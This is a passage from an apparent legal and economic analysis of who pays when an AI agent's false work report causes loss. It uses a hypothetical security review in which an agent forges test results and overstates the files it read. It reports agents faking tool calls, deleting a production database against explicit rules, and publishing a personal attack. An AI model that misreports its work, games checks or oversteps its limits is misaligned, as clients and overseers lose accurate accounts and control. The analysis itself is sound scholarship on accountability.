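The best legal support for this is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a negligent supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders. A dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely financial. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. In a case about an agent, developers' published findings on false completion claims could similarly show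 that the developer knew or should have known of the risk. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer is more closely tied to its agent than an employer is to an employee, because the developer made the agent.

The proposal also makes carelessness easier to prove. Normally a claimant must offer enough evidence of carelessness to get the case to a jury, which in an AI case usually means hiring an expert. Ramakrishnan would let a clear malfunction serve as that evidence. A malfunction could be behaviour that would be seriously unlawful in a human or that violates a clear expectation of safety. The jury could then find for the claimant but would not have to. One reason for the rule is that many people who understand these systems used to work for the developers, hold shares in them or depend on them for access.

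The forged tests fit this proposal well, because a human consultant who invented test results to get a review accepted would be committing fraud. The false figure of 40 fits less clearly, because a human might have miscounted, and a report that only left out the gap would be even harder to fit. If the court accepted the duty, the client could claim the whole $600,000. Under the earlier 60–40 split, the developer's separate share would rise from $60,000 to $360,000.

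The client would still have to show that it was reasonable to rely on the report. Ramakrishnan's case for the duty is strongest when the agent's behaviour meets every requirement of deceit, including reasonable reliance, and he treats unjustified reliance as a harder question. The developer would therefore point again to the spot check that the consultancy skipped. That argument is weaker against the client, which had paid a specialist to do the checking.

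The malfunction rule is weaker when the malfunction is common. Courts let a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that usually happens because someone was careless. But every model in OverclaimBench often misled, so a developer could argue that false reports reflect the limits of the technology and are not evidence of whether it was careful. The client would do better to combine the rule with evidence of the $2 check, which shows what this developer could have done.

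Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. A developer that printed the file count, ran a checker and still let an occasional forgery through might owe nothing, leaving the client to bear the loss. Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence leaves some victims without compensation, and says that what the new duties should require and whether to recognise them are both difficult questions.

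### Yao's sorting rule

Ramakrishnan asks what the agent's behaviour would amount to if a human had done it. Yao instead examines how far the agent departed from its assigned task, using a framework that draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan together. Yao uses the framework to sort each step of an agent's work into one of three kinds of interaction.

In pure tool use, a person controls every step, as with a calculator, and ordinary product law applies. In collaboration, either the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and the person acts on it. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it.

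To classify a harmful step, a court would check the log for a goal set by a human, a chain of subgoals or tool calls linking that goal to the step, and permission to take the step. It would also ask whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or affecting a third party.

Each kind of interaction has a legal counterpart. An agent that chooses its own means resembles an independent contractor, and a customer is generally not responsible for a contractor's methods. Advice from an agent falls under the rules on professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation, so the professional must question it, but only as far as the agent's interface allows. Drift resembles a frolic in employment law, where an employee abandons the job for his own purposes and the employer stops being responsible. In that case, Yao would hold the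 developer strictly liable for a defective design.

The audit example shows how much depends on the classification.

| Step in the audit example | Yao's category | Who would bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invents tests as a means of delivering the review | Collaboration, with the agent choosing the means | Mainly the developer, for failing to constrain the agent |
| The agent stops reviewing and aims only to look finished | Autonomous drift | The developer alone, under strict liability |
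| The consultancy reads the report and acts on it | Collaboration, with the agent advising | Shared, depending on what the interface revealed |

All three descriptions are reasonable. The log can show that the agent ran no tests, but it probably contains no record of a decision to look finished, so the court cannot tell from it whether the agent chose a bad means to its goal or replaced the goal. Yao expects an incident to pass through several categories and sees this as a reason to examine it step by step. That is a sensible way to work out what happened, but it is less helpful for dividing a single $600,000 loss when the steps implicate different people.

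The comparison with a frolic is also weaker than it seems. In employment law, a frolic releases the employer and leaves the employee to pay. An AI agent cannot pay, so the claim against the developer has to rest on product liability, where the client again faces the economic loss rule. Whatever the agent did, the consultancy still owes the client the review it promised.

#### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

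Under Yao's standard of care, developers should build agents that ask for confirmation before a high-risk action, show how certain they are and where their information came from, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep a log that nobody can alter.

A confirmation step would not have helped the client in the audit example, because the harm came from actions the agent never took. Yao notes that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can already require approval before an agent edits a file or runs a command, but an agent needs no approval to write a false sentence in its report. Disclosure is more useful if the software, rather than the model, supplies the facts. A confidence score from the model that invented the tests would be no more reliable than the tests. A check on factual claims before the agent makes them is the most relevant measure. Yao mentions it as one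 way to keep an agent on course, and it closely resembles the checker proposed earlier.

Yao would treat an interface that presents a wrong answer with false certainty as "functionally" a negligent misrepresentation. That stretches section 552, which concerns false information, to cover a failure to display doubts. The client doesn't need this extension because the report itself was false.

The standard lets a court check whether a feature exists without judging the quality of a model's output. But Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that users may get used to confirmation requests or be overwhelmed by displays of uncertainty. A developer might also install all four features in a way that technically complies but changes little.

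### How contracts move the loss

The consultancy received the false report directly, so it would be the natural claimant for misrepresentation if it had not accepted the developer's terms. Such terms typically provide the service "as is", which removes implied promises about quality, and make the customer responsible for checking the output. The OpenAI terms of use for individuals that took effect in December 2024 required users to "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case", with human review where appropriate. A developer can cite such a clause to argue that relying on an unchecked report was unjustified.

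Liability caps matter more. The same OpenAI terms limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms capped liability at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months and excluded liability for lost profits and lost data. Companies often revise these terms, and large customers sometimes negotiate their own.

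An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal bill. The indemnities that AI developers advertise to business customers mostly cover copyright claims, so they would not help the consultancy. Business terms may also require the customer to indemnify the developer against third-party claims over the customer's use of the service.

Suppose the consultancy paid the developer $2,400 over the year, both companies can pay what they owe, and the developer is 60% at fault. The parties would then bear the client's $600,000 loss as follows.

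| Arrangement | Client bears | Consultancy bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contractual limits | $0 | $240,000 | $360,000 |
| Developer's liability to the consultancy capped at fees paid | $0 | $597,600 | $2,400 |
| The same cap, and the consultancy's liability to the client capped at its $20,000 fee | $580,000 | $17,600 | $2,400 |
| Client wins in tort against both, and the consultancy must indemnify the developer | $0 | $600,000 | $0 |

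In the second and third rows, the client sues only the consultancy, which then tries to recover from the developer. In the second row, the cap leaves the consultancy with 99.6% of the loss, even though the developer was mostly at fault. If the consultancy also has a cap, nearly all of the loss passes to the client.

The fourth row shows why a developer that loses to a client may still end up paying nothing. The cap does not bind the client, but a broad indemnity lets the developer recover the money from the consultancy. Many courts will enforce an indemnity for a company's own carelessness only if the contract very clearly covers it, and many states refuse to enforce caps on liability for fraud or gross negligence. The consultancy therefore has reason to investigate what the developer knew about false reports before it accepts the cap.

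### The Federal Trade Commission

Contracts between companies do not bind the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which can act against deceptive business conduct under section 5 of the FTC Act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objects to companies blaming their agents. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). Ferguson said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions.

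That description does not fit the audit example very well, because nobody told the agent to forge tests. Brinsa raises a similar difficulty with an incident at PocketOS, a small software company, where a coding agent broke explicit safety rules and deleted the production database in about nine seconds. But the agent used only access that people had left available to it. Similarly, the developer in the audit example let the agent report on its own work without any check.

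Brinsa stresses that Ferguson's remarks are not law, and they are also narrower than they sound. As a commissioner in 2024, Ferguson opposed a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews, because he did not think a provider should be liable merely because customers could misuse its product. The FTC set aside the resulting order in December 2025. But Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. Under that approach, a developer faces more legal risk from advertising that its agent's reports are reliable than from selling an agent that sometimes files false ones.

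The FTC takes a similar position in a draft policy statement, which it published in July 2026 and opened for comment until the end of that month. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that the draft expressly applies section 5 to AI products. According to Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws*, the draft does not treat inaccurate output as a violation in itself. It targets deliberate design choices that put other objectives ahead of what consumers reasonably expect, and suggests that boilerplate disclaimers are unlikely to cure the problem. A developer that knowingly kept rewarding its agents for appearing to have finished their work might fit that description, but one that had not noticed it was doing so probably would not.

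Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the agency has also opened a formal inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, reportedly covering safety controls on agents and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. None of this would compensate the client, since private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act. However, an investigation could bring out internal documents showing what a developer knew about false reports, which the client might later use in its own case.

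## Proving what the agent did

Whichever claim the client in the audit example brings, it must prove that the agent skipped the flawed file and that this led to the loss. Fabrication makes both harder to prove. If an employee forgets to run a test, the records normally contain no result, and an investigator can notice that it is missing. Because the agent forged the missing results, someone investigating the break-in from the consultancy's records would find that the software appeared to pass its tests, and might look for another cause, such as a stolen password. The client might then never suspect that it has a claim.

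### The account, the transcript and outside traces

The agent's own account is everything it wrote for others to read, including the completion report and the forged results. Other systems also keep records independent of that account and the transcript, such as the access log of a server the agent connected to.

| Record | Who holds it | How long it usually lasts | Could the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
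| Agent's own account | Consultancy and client | As long as either keeps the document | Yes, the agent wrote it |
| Transcript | Developer, consultancy or both, depending on where the agent runs | Often only weeks | Yes, if the agent can write to the place where it is stored |
| Independent traces | Client, consultancy and hosting companies | Days to years | Only with administrator access to those systems |

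In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code stored its session transcripts on the user's computer and deleted them after 30 days by default. A consultancy that learns of a break-in months later may therefore have the agent's false report but not the transcript that disproves it.

The transcript can also contain fabrications, because it stores the model's own messages alongside real tool results. METR found faked tool calls in the transcripts of the Hugging Face incident. An agent can also run a real command that only prints "all tests passed". The software then logs the command and its output accurately, so an expert will notice the forgery only by reading what the command did.

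Only the text a command returned shows that the agent read a file, so a log that keeps commands but not results cannot be used to establish which files the agent read. Subagents' records matter too. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 delegated work in 61 of its 100 runs. A client who obtained only the main agent's transcript from such a run could wrongly accuse the agent of skipping files that a subagent had read.

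Independent traces are most useful for exposing the forged tests. Many security tests send requests to a running copy of the software, and the server that hosts it would normally log them. If that log is empty for the day of the review, the tests probably never ran. The traces are weaker evidence about the 13 files. Most computers do not log every file a program reads, and if the consultancy downloaded all 40 files at the start, the server's log will show 40 downloads regardless of which files the agent opened afterwards.

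Some cases will have no single transcript. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. Yao expects the evidence in that case to include configuration files, blog drafts, publication times and records of which model was running.

Yao recommends keeping a tamper-evident log. A common way to do this is to give each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code, so that changing an old entry makes the later codes wrong. Someone who controls the whole log could still change an entry and recalculate the codes, but an outsider with a copy of the latest original code could detect the change. The method also can't detect an entry that was false when it was first recorded.

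### Why a confession proves little

An agent can't reliably explain why it did something, because the model has no reliable access to the process that produced the earlier step. Its answer can sound like a candid admission, as when Lemkin's agent said it had "panicked", but the model composes that answer from the text in its context, including the user's accusation. If the developer has since updated the agent, a different model may be answering.

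An AI model's account of how it did a task can be wrong. In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked a Claude model how it had added 36 and 59, and it described carrying the one, as schools teach. When they examined its internal activity, they found that one pathway had estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit.

An agent accused of skipping files may also confess whether or not it skipped them, much as ChatGPT agreed with Dela Torre that her lawyer had "gaslit" her. A confession is still a useful lead. If the agent admits that it never opened the login code, an investigator can check this against the transcript, which is much better evidence.

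### Disclosure and lost records in the United States

In a US federal lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other and subpoena them from outsiders, provided the burden is proportionate to the case. A judge can compel anyone who refuses. Even if the client sued only the consultancy, it could therefore seek the transcript from the developer, though federal privacy law may require the consultancy's consent.

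Judges have already ordered disclosure of AI records on a large scale. In *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. She later ordered it to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

A court order cannot recover a transcript that the developer has already deleted. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have preserved electronic records for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can tell jurors that they may presume the records were unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

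The duty to preserve records begins only when a party should expect a lawsuit. Suppose the consultancy delivers its review in June, the developer's system deletes the transcript in July, and the intruder breaks in during November. The developer will probably face no penalty, because in July nobody had a reason to expect a claim. If it deleted the transcript in December, after a letter from the client's lawyer, it could face a serious penalty.

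If logs are missing or selectively designed, Yao would let a court draw an adverse inference against the party that controlled the logging, or shift the burden of proof to that party. This would give developers a strong reason to keep transcripts. But transcripts often contain confidential material, and some customers insist on quick deletion. A consultancy that asked for quick deletion could hardly blame the developer for the missing log, but the consultancy's client never agreed to the deletion.

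### The malfunction doctrine

US courts sometimes let a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed, without proof of the specific defect. Under the Restatement, the failure must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and the evidence must show that it was not solely the result of other causes. In *Speller v. Sears, Roebuck* (2003), a woman died in a house fire that her family blamed on the refrigerator's wiring. The defendants said grease on the stove had started it. New York's highest court let the case go to a jury because the family's experts had offered evidence ruling out the stove.

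If an agent reports opening 40 files but its own log shows 27, the false report looks like the kind of failure that ordinarily comes from a defect. A defect would be harder to infer if the agent opened a flawed file and missed the flaw, since competent human reviewers miss flaws too.

The client would also have to rule out other explanations, such as the consultancy telling the agent to describe the review as complete or an employee editing the report. The transcript is the obvious way to exclude both, so the doctrine helps more when the transcript survives but nobody can explain the model's behaviour than when the transcript is gone. Ramakrishnan's proposal to allow a similar inference of carelessness has the same limit. Even if the jury infers a defect, the client must still connect it to the break-in.

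### European disclosure duties and presumptions

The EU's 2024 product liability directive gives claimants more help with proof. The client cannot claim under it, but the patient in the hospital example could. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

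The court must presume that the agent was defective if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, or if the patient proves either an obvious malfunction in ordinary use or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm. Once there is a defect, the court must presume that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. For example, a penicillin reaction is a typical result of skipping an allergy record.

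Under the directive, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulty proving it after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The outcome is less clear if the developer deleted the log before anyone complained, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the developer's disposal. The patient would then probably have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

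The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The developer and the business using the system will each have to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period.

An amendment reported by the National Law Review in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The duties might cover the hospital's agent if the law treats it as a medical device, but they normally would not cover an agent that reviews ordinary business software. Six months is also a short time to keep logs when a flaw can stay hidden. A log from a June review would still exist after a November break-in but might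 be gone by January.

The two laws reinforce each other. According to the directive's preamble, a court can presume that a product is defective if it lacks the means of logging that EU or national law requires.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

The Post Office cases in Britain show what can happen when courts trust false computer records. Subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed, run many of the country's post office branches. From 1999 the Post Office moved their accounts onto Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold, and if the branch held less, the Post Office generally made the subpostmaster pay the difference.

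Some of these shortfalls did not exist. In 2015, a user at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to transfer £8,000 in cash to another office. The screen did not appear to respond, so the user pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the transfer four times and created a false discrepancy of £24,000.

The Post Office could bring private prosecutions without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* reports that it also used the threat of prosecution to make subpostmasters cover unexplained shortfalls. Before Horizon, an average of six subpostmasters or staff were convicted each year. That average then rose by 766%. There were reportedly more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 (Mayer Brown, 2025).

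#### The presumption that the computer was right

The repeal of section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made these prosecutions easier. The section had required a prosecutor relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. The Post Office had supported the change, calling the requirement "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint".

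Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), if a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that it was working correctly. But in the Post Office Horizon cases, subpostmasters could see only their own branch's accounts, while the Post Office and Fujitsu had the records of known faults. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (2022) describes the difficulty of challenging the presumption as often insurmountable when a large institution runs the system.

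Infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal* recounts that Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more disclosure about Horizon. A jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal later observed that each successful prosecution appeared to reinforce Horizon's reliability.

In December 2019, after hundreds of subpostmasters sued the Post Office, the High Court found that Horizon's faults had caused false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by legislation in May 2024.

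The Ministry of Justice, as quoted by BCS, the British professional body for computing, blames the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence. It doubts that changing the presumption that computers work correctly would protect against such failures. That explanation seems incomplete. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Horizon worked, so they had less reason to look for faults, and defendants could not overcome the presumption without the fault records.

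#### The state of reform

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry asked for evidence on the presumption. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to replace it. Where someone could reasonably challenge computer evidence, the amendment would have required the court to be satisfied that the evidence was reliable. She withdrew it on 10 March, after discussions with the minister. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot's impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. He also quoted her as writing that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered.

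The rule committee's minutes for 20 March and 12 June 2026 record no discussion of computer evidence, and the presumption appears to remain in force. The Post Office has been opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting system.

In the US, a proposed federal rule of evidence, Rule 707, would subject some machine-generated evidence to the reliability test for expert witnesses. The proposal was open for public comment when the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) appeared in December. Utah's own Rule 707 took effect in March 2026.

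#### Horizon and the audit example

The Ministry suggested limiting reform to evidence that software generates, including AI output, and excluding material that a device only records. By that standard, a completion report needs proof of its reliability, while a log of tool calls looks more like a recording. But the log also warrants caution, because Horizon's lists of branch transactions looked like recordings and could still be wrong.

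The consultancy could be in the same position as a subpostmaster. Suppose the developer produces a log showing that the agent displayed a warning about the 13 files, but the consultancy says there was none. Only the developer can inspect the software that made the log. In the Lords debate, Baroness Kidron asked how a person could challenge such evidence without proper access to the system behind it. The consultancy would need the complete log and the developer's records of known faults, not just a screenshot chosen by the developer.

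### Records that would settle causation

The client must connect the unopened file to the break-in and show that an honest report would have prevented it. The following records would resolve most of that dispute.

- **The attacked server's logs**, ideally with a forensic copy of the machine, would show how the intruder got in. If the intruder used a stolen password, the claim fails.
- **The software's version history** would show whether the flaw was already in the unopened file on the day of the review or whether a programmer added it later.
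- **The complete transcript**, with tool results, subagents' records and the consultancy's instructions, would show whether any text from that file reached the agent.
- **Logs from the systems supposedly tested** would show whether the security tests ran, without relying on the developer's records.
- **The consultancy's messages and past jobs** would show what it saw before delivering the review, and whether it usually sent the agent back when a report admitted a gap.
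- **Repeat runs of the same agent version on the 13 files** would give a better estimate of whether it would have found this flaw than the 83.2% average from OverclaimBench. The developer would have to have kept that version.
- **The client's repair records** would show how quickly it fixed flaws that reviewers reported. Even if the consultancy had certainly sent the agent back, a client that fixed only 60% of reported flaws in time would have had about a 49.9% chance of avoiding the loss (0.832 × 0.6), just short of the balance of probabilities.

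## What blaming the operator does to developers' incentives

Even with complete records, a court that finds both companies careless must still decide how much each should pay. Companies take precautions partly to avoid paying damages, so in the audit example, a rule that puts the whole loss on the consultancy may give the developer less reason to make sure its next agent reports its work truthfully.

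Economists usually assume that a company takes a precaution only if it costs less than the liability it avoids. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning, from Steven Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law, to AI agents. The loss should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties can reduce it, each should bear some of the loss, because a party that never pays will do too little. Current law often doesn't divide liability this way. The person who approves an agent's last step may be liable while the designer of the component that caused the error is not.

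### The cheapest way to prevent the loss

In the earlier hypothetical, each job carried a 1 in 2,000 chance of a $600,000 loss, or $300 of expected loss, and the developer's $2 automatic check removed 80% of it. Now suppose the consultancy has two precautions of its own. For $60, an engineer can spot-check the work by reading a few files and rerunning one test, which halves whatever risk remains. For $900, the engineer can review all the software again, which removes 90% of the remaining risk.

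The best arrangement has the lowest total of precaution costs and remaining expected loss. The last column repeats the calculation for a $6 million loss, which raises the expected loss to $3,000 a job. All figures are hypothetical.

| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Total cost per job, $600,000 loss | Total cost per job, $6 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $300 | $3,000 |
| Developer's check | $2 | $62 | $602 |
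| Spot check | $60 | $210 | $1,560 |
| Developer's check and spot check | $62 | $92 | $362 |
| Full review | $900 | $930 | $1,200 |
| Developer's check and full review | $902 | $908 | $962 |

For the $600,000 loss, the developer's check alone is the cheapest option, at $62 per job. Adding the spot check would cost $60 and save only another $30. But if the law makes only the consultancy pay, the developer has no direct reason to spend $2 on its check. The consultancy will do the spot check, because $210 per job is the lowest cost it can reach alone. Over 10,000 jobs, the developer saves $20,000 and the total cost rises by $1.48 million.

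A consultancy with a searchable transcript could lower the total to $106 by running the $25 search described earlier, but that is still more than $62. The search would add little once the developer's check was in place, because both test for the same mismatch between the report and the log.

Making only the developer pay works for the $600,000 loss but not for the $6 million loss. In the larger case, the developer's check leaves $600 of expected loss. A $60 spot check by the consultancy would halve that, but a consultancy that can't be held liable has no financial reason to do it, so the total cost stays at $602 instead of falling to $362. On these figures, the spot check is worth adding whenever the possible loss exceeds $1.2 million.

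Many different splits of the loss can give both companies a reason to act. A developer that bears only 2% of the loss would still gain by adding the check, even if the consultancy already does spot checks. The consultancy needs to bear more than 20% of the $6 million loss before the spot check is worth $60 to it. The 60–40 split used earlier easily meets both conditions.

The split matters more for expensive precautions. Suppose retraining the model would cost $100 a job and avoid $150 of expected loss. A developer that always pays 60% of the loss would save only $90, so it would not retrain. Negligence law can partly correct this. If the consultancy has taken reasonable care and the developer has not, only the developer is at fault, and it may have to pay for the whole loss.

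These incentives also depend on how much each company would actually pay. If a contract capped the developer's liability at the $2,400 in fees from the earlier example, its expected liability would be only $1.20 a job, and the $2 check would not be worth adding. If the consultancy had only $50,000 to pay damages with, its expected liability would be $25 a job, so it would skip the $60 spot check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that businesses using AI will check it too little whenever they bear only part of the harm it causes.

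### A model in which buyers cannot see accuracy

The table assumes that everyone knows how well each precaution works. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies what happens when the developer knows more than its customers. The paper's mathematical model has a developer, an expert who may buy the developer's AI system, and a third party whom the expert's decision may harm.

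The expert chooses between a safe course and a risky one, which pays more but sometimes causes harm greater than the gain. In the audit example, the risky course would be delivering the review. The AI recommends one of them, and when it hallucinates, its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the recommendation, which exposes only some hallucinations. The developer can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, but only the developer knows how much it has spent.

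If only the expert is liable, the expert makes the right decisions, checking when checking is worth the cost and taking the risky course only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy beyond the publicly known state of the technology, because customers cannot see the extra accuracy and so will not pay more for it, and the developer owes no damages when the system fails.

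If the developer is liable instead, it invests until a little more accuracy costs as much as the damages it avoids. For each unit of accuracy, the avoided damages are

*qH*/2,

where *q* is the probability that the risky course is harmful and *H* is the size of the harm. The figure is halved because a hallucinating system recommends the safe course half the time anyway. If the expert checks and catches a fraction *m* of the hallucinations, the avoided damages fall to (1 − *m*)*qH*/2. An expert who catches 80% therefore leaves the developer with a fifth of its original incentive. This leads to the uncomfortable result that better human checking can make the AI less accurate than it should be.

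Developer liability also tends to make experts careless, especially those with little reputation to lose, because they can follow a favourable recommendation and leave the developer to pay. The paper therefore concludes that operator liability is better only if it leads to worthwhile checking that would not otherwise happen, and only while the technology is fairly unreliable. Once the system is accurate enough, developer liability is always better.

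In the illustration, the dividing line is a baseline accuracy of about 65%. At that level the recommendation is right about 83% of the time, since some hallucinations are correct by luck. This figure doesn't carry over directly to real agents, but the reasoning gives the developer in the audit example a respectable argument. In OverclaimBench, 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report, so operator checks are still valuable for long reviews.

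The developer's argument against liability weakens if reports are cheap to improve. At the dividing line in the illustration, a liable developer raises accuracy only from 65% to about 76%. A $2 check that removes 80% of the risk achieves much more for the money.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the expert has checked the output. Experts then check too much, sometimes just to escape liability. Once the AI is good enough that experts no longer check, the developer is never liable and stops investing. With neither party liable, the expert is careless and the developer does not invest.

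The model treats the cost and success rate of checking as fixed, which does not suit the audit example. A developer can make checking easier by providing a searchable transcript or harder by hiding it, and fabricated evidence makes checking less effective. A rule that makes only the operator pay gives the developer no direct reason to fix either problem. The model also assumes there is only one developer and that both parties can pay in full.

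### A model in which prices reward safety

Markets produce better results in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), which models one provider selling access to a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose customer chatbots may give bad legal advice about cancelling bookings. Only the agencies bear the cost of such mistakes.

The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each firm then negotiates its own fee, decides how much to spend on further safety training, and competes for customers. Although the provider pays nothing when something goes wrong, it has a reason to invest in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model. Each improvement also benefits every firm, so the provider's return grows with the number of firms.

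But the provider may still invest too little, because it shares the gain with its customers. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, charges a subscription, and must collect four times as much safety data to double the benefit. If its customers also do some safety training themselves, the provider will collect only about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. The customers would be better off paying for more, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has decided how much to collect.

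Tsoy also models provider liability and finds a broadly similar outcome, which challenges the view that liability will transform developers' behaviour. If the price already reflects safety, moving liability from the customer to the provider may change the price more than the product. However, the model covers ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, and its main measure of welfare does not directly count harm to consumers. The reasoning about price also leaves out clients who never agreed to it.

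The two models' conclusions about operator liability differ so much mainly because they assume buyers know different things. In Tsoy's model, firms know how much the provider has invested before they negotiate, while the expert in the other model does not. De Chiara and colleagues test this assumption and find that operator liability alone leads the developer to invest the right amount if accuracy is public.

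### Whether operators would pay for the check

A developer can use that finding to defend operator liability. If the consultancy has to pay for every loss, the $2 check cuts its costs from $210 a job to $60, before the developer's charge, so it should be willing to pay up to $150 a job for the check. The developer could charge $50 and both companies would gain, without a court ordering the developer to add the check.

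This argument works even if the consultancy's liability is capped at its $20,000 fee. Its expected liability is then $10 a job, and the check removes $8 of that, so the check is still worth buying for $2. A developer that refused to offer the check would risk losing customers to one that did.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that firms often improve safety without liability because their sales may fall if their products hurt customers. Lawsuits also cost, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses for each dollar that reaches a victim. They conclude that product liability is often unwarranted for products subject to strong market forces and regulation, but may be desirable where these are weak.

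Market pressure for truthful reports is probably weak, because a customer who believes a false report has no reason to complain. Suppose the consultancy runs 100 security reviews a year. Its chance of a year without a loss is about 95% with an agent that lacks the check and about 99% with one that has it, so years of experience might not reveal which agent is safer. The developer can learn much more by testing the agent and, where its contracts allow, by examining transcripts from thousands of jobs.

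Competition could even reward misreporting. A buyer comparing two agents may prefer one that falsely reports reviewing all 40 files to one that honestly reports reviewing only 27. A training grader that scores only the final report makes the same mistake.

Published tests help close this gap. A buyer can now compare misreporting rates for many well-known models and ask a seller for its product's rate. But a model's scores vary between tests, and a company that builds an agent on someone else's model may not have tested the two together. Buyers are also unlikely to ask unless they already know that false reports are common.

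A printed count of the files an agent opened is easier to sell than better training, because the buyer can see it. The market argument is therefore fairly convincing for the count, but less so for training an agent to admit failure, where the customer sees no new feature and must trust the developer's figures. Publicity is similarly biased towards visible failures. After Lemkin's complaints, the safeguards Replit announced mostly concerned the deleted database rather than the false test reports.

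Operator liability can affect developers indirectly by changing how much people use their products, but the effect may be hard to predict. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a US health rule under which physicians can be liable for relying on AI that works less well for disadvantaged patients. In the model, the AI's design changes as the physician's liability increases, which can lead to overuse of AI at low levels of liability, underuse at intermediate levels and overuse again at high levels. Liability meant to protect disadvantaged patients can instead reduce their access to AI.

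### The costs of making developers pay

The most obvious objection to developer liability is that it makes operators careless. Some of the best evidence on this comes from a 1994 US law that ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once they were 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used that cut-off in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* to study how owners and pilots responded.

Tabarrok's summary in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) reports that the end of manufacturers' liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident. The manufacturers had built the planes decades earlier, so they could not have changed the original design in response. The likely explanation is that owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer.

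This is good evidence that users respond to who pays, even when their own lives are at risk. We can learn little from it about how liability affects a manufacturer's next design, because the study deliberately covered planes already in use. The result also concerns users who might have collected damages themselves. In the audit example, the client can still sue the consultancy for breach of contract, so making the developer liable too would not free the consultancy from liability.

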